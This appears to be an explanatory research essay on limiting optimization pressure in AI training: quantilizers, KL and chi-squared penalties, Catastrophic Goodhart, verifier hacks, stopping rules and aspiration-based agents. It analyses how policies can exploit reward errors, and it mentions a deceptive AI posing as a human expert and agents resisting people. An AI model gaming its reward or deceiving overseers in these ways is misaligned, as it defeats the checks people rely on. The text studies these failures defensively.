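Many developers already use a KL penalty, and one that always refers to the original policy doesn't weaken just because training continues. But KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one rare action has a very large density ratio. If a model raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to 1% and otherwise behaves as before, that output becomes ten million times as likely, yet the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a larger KL divergence, 2.3 nats, but makes no output more than ten times as likely.

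The chi-squared penalty weights rare actions more heavily. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) computes it by averaging the density ratio itself over the agent's behaviour and subtracting 1. The table sets each measure to its value for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 and shows the highest risk of catastrophe that each would then allow if the base risk is one in a million.

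| What the designer limits | Level | Highest permitted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | 20% |

These are worst cases, and the exact solution to KL-penalized training is more constrained. *GARDO* (2025) points out that this solution changes the relative odds of two outputs only according to the difference in their rewards, divided by the penalty coefficient *β*. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no density ratio can therefore rise above *e*^(1/*β*), which is about 148 at *β* = 0.2 and nearly 500 million at *β* = 0.05. So a bounded reward and a strong penalty together provide a quantilizer-style guarantee, as long as training reaches the exact solution and nobody resets the reference.

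A KL penalty can fail completely when rewards are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that, with such an error, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy, but no more true utility than the original.

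The construction moves a little probability onto outputs with enormous errors. Suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, so errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. The policy can gain the same 15 points with less divergence by using more extreme errors. If it raises the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, the divergence is only 0.0003 nats, even though those outputs are now ten trillion times likelier.

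Selection by threshold has a similar weakness. Keeping only the options that score above some level is the same as quantilizing with *q* equal to their share of the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true utility of the remaining options returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. This happens because almost every extremely high score comes from an extreme error. Repeated quantilization with exact refits also raises the threshold, so it can end with options that are no better on average than ones drawn from the base distribution. A cap on total selection may therefore protect usefulness as well as safety.

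If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for random text and for a chat model's responses were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward. Producing the best text they found in 1% of outputs would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but less than 0.03 to the average reward, so exploiting these models this way isn't worthwhile.

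Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality. If only options of middling quality ever receive large errors, the highest scores go almost entirely to those options, and stronger selection eventually stops finding excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence may explain why over-optimization occurs with real reward models despite their light tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of current training methods.

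Pass-or-fail scores are a more favourable case. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) considers a checker that accepts all correct answers but also some incorrect ones, called "hacks". For any one prompt, the ideal KL-penalized policy keeps the ratio of hacks to accepted answers the same as in the original model, because all accepted answers have the same reward. Repeated updates don't change the ratio either. If the original model gives a correct answer 5% of the time and a hack 0.005% of the time, about one answer in 1,000 is a hack after full optimization. No output becomes more than about 20 times as likely as it was in the original model. Real training updates the model on many prompts at once, and the paper finds that interactions between prompts can both suppress and amplify hacking.

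None of these penalties measures whether an answer is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about KL penalties and the gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues proposed, which favours regions where small changes to the model matter less. The gradient penalty's correction can vanish while the policy still produces incorrect answers.

A strong penalty can also limit performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that staying close to a mediocre reference policy keeps the agent mediocre, while a weaker penalty lets it exploit errors in the reward. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced exploitation in image generators but performed worse than the paper's own method without one. In the grid environments of *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, there was often no suitable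 weight for a KL penalty on state visits. In two of the four environments, no weight ranked the truly best policy first in any of the 20 cases tested.

### Rules for when to stop

A stopping rule relies on signs that the process is still improving, instead of the estimate of base risk that a cap requires. Abram Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* stresses that the output of each quantilization must be better than the last, or errors can accumulate. The comment that proposed halving the risk in every round gives a broader rule, under which the process may continue only while it can safely rule out the current and past systems in favour of something better. The new system might have to improve on several measures at once, such as its answers to example questions, the apparent safety of its reasoning, and the quality of the value function and safe distribution it proposes.

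Requiring improvement on several measures makes it less likely that the process continues by luck. If a worthless change has an even chance of looking better on each of four independent measures, it passes all four one time in 16. But the measures may not be independent in Demski's design, because earlier systems do the judging and one flaw in their judgement could raise all four scores together. A process that exploits such a flaw might improve on every measure indefinitely, so the rule would never stop it.

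The rule can also become a form of selection if the developer reruns a failed round until it passes. Stopping for good after a failure adds no pressure on what the round produces. With a pass rate of one in 16, rerunning can make a harmful outcome up to 16 times more likely, and a cap on total selection would have to count this as another four bits.

The same comment suggests taking smaller steps, by drawing candidates from systems close to the current one instead of from all possible systems. The designer then has to assume only that catastrophic changes are rare near a well-behaved system. However, "close" is hard to define. A system might give almost the same answers as its predecessor but propose a value function that leads the next system to reverse its goals. A stricter definition could also compare the systems that each candidate would produce, and the systems those would produce in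 turn, but every extra comparison makes sampling harder.

Another commenter prefers to let the system act freely only in an approved list of situations and follow a safe baseline policy everywhere else. People would extend the list over time. If the list is too short, the system fails at its task, which is easy to notice. Demski replied that a system only slightly more capable than any human, with slightly wrong values, could still do damage that is hard to notice, for example by influencing the direction of alignment research. He also objected to any safety argument that rests on "it's probably fine" without an estimate of the probability.

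### Passing a target forward

All the safeguards so far restrain an agent that tries to raise its score. Jobst Heitzig and others have designed agents that try to meet a target instead. Their basic algorithm, in *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, gives the agent an "aspiration", which is a value that the expected total of some quantity should equal. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that it could reach from every state and after every action. It then repeats these steps:

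1. For each action, take the current target, or the nearest value that the action can still achieve, as that action's own target.
2. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
3. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make their average equal the current target.
4. After seeing the result, set the new target at the same relative position within the new state's range.

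The post's example is a robot that shops for apples. It can stay at home and get none, walk to a market and buy three or six, or take a bus that reaches the market two times in three. Its target is an average of 2.5 apples. If it considers walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys three apples, for an average of 2.5. If it considers the bus, which can yield between 2 and 4 apples on average, the target lies a quarter of the way up that range, so the robot takes the bus. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so it aims a quarter of the way up, at 3.75, by buying three apples with probability 3/4 and six with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market only two times in three, the overall average is again 2.5.

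The proof works backwards from the end of the task and shows that every step preserves the expected total. The agent therefore meets any achievable target, provided its model of the world is correct. Step-by-step quantilization, by contrast, pushes the score upwards at every decision. Over 100 decisions with normally distributed scores, on average a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 gains 175 standard deviations, while an aspiration-based agent with an average target gains nothing.

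*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to goals that involve several quantities and allow a range of outcomes, such as buying ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. For three quantities, the agent finds four reference policies whose expected results form the corners of a tetrahedron around an acceptable point. It then keeps its targets inside the corresponding tetrahedron at each later state. The computation for each task grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

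The guarantee covers only averages. An agent with the task of restoring the climate could meet its temperature target by randomly causing either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect. The algorithm is designed to avoid such gambles but doesn't avoid all of them. If an action can't achieve the current target, the action's target moves to the nearest end of its achievable range, and an agent that takes this action behaves like a maximizer or a minimizer from then on. Heitzig's post suggests calculating the ranges from more moderate policies. It also considers rescaling targets instead of moving them this way, which avoids more extremes but makes the total vary more. With rescaling, an agent with a target of one apple over two days would end up with none or two half the time.

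An aspiration also does not prevent harms outside the measured quantities. The robot could meet its target by stealing apples, and an agent with a modest goal may still resist people who get in its way. Dima and colleagues therefore use safety criteria to choose among the actions that would meet the target. One criterion favours actions that leave the agent less able to make the world unpredictable, and another favours actions close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people. They advise against optimizing these criteria fully, since that would bring back the original problem. They also show how to limit the probability of undesirable events, but the designer must name those events, whereas a quantilizer's limit covers harms that nobody has thought of.

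The target has to stay moderate across tasks. In the apple example, the household sets each week's target at 26 minus its current stock, so buying three too many one week lowers the next target by three. If a developer instead set each new target at the best result so far, the targets would keep rising, much as the quantile does in repeated selection.

### What the limits cost in usefulness

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn makes the general objection that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution. More selection makes both more likely, so it might find a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life or a deceptive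 AI pretending to be one.

The size of this problem depends on how often the base distribution succeeds compared with how often it causes a catastrophe. To raise a success rate from one in 100 to near certainty, an agent needs a density ratio of about 100. If the base risk is one in a million, the risk is at most one in 10,000. For a task that people complete one time in a million, near certainty needs a ratio of about a million, and the bound no longer limits the risk. Jermyn's objection is therefore strongest for superhuman work and much weaker for tasks that people sometimes do well.

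Jermyn also objects that sampling yields few bits for the compute it uses, which gives developers a strong reason to refit. Sampling alone takes about a million samples per answer to reach 20 bits, but 20 exact rounds of best-of-2, refitting after each, reach the same total with two samples per training example per round. Refitting makes selection take much less compute, but each bit still weakens the guarantee by the same amount.

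One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of optimizer when the base distribution is safe and light filtering is enough, not to make generative models safer. The commenter expected the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less in practice than harmful behaviour already present in the training data. To reduce the compute needed for sampling, the commenter suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs. Each answer would then take little compute, but training the student is also a refit. A student that learns exactly from the best of 1,000 samples can have a density ratio of nearly 1,000, which would use up almost all of the allowance in the earlier example before anyone quantilizes the student's own outputs.
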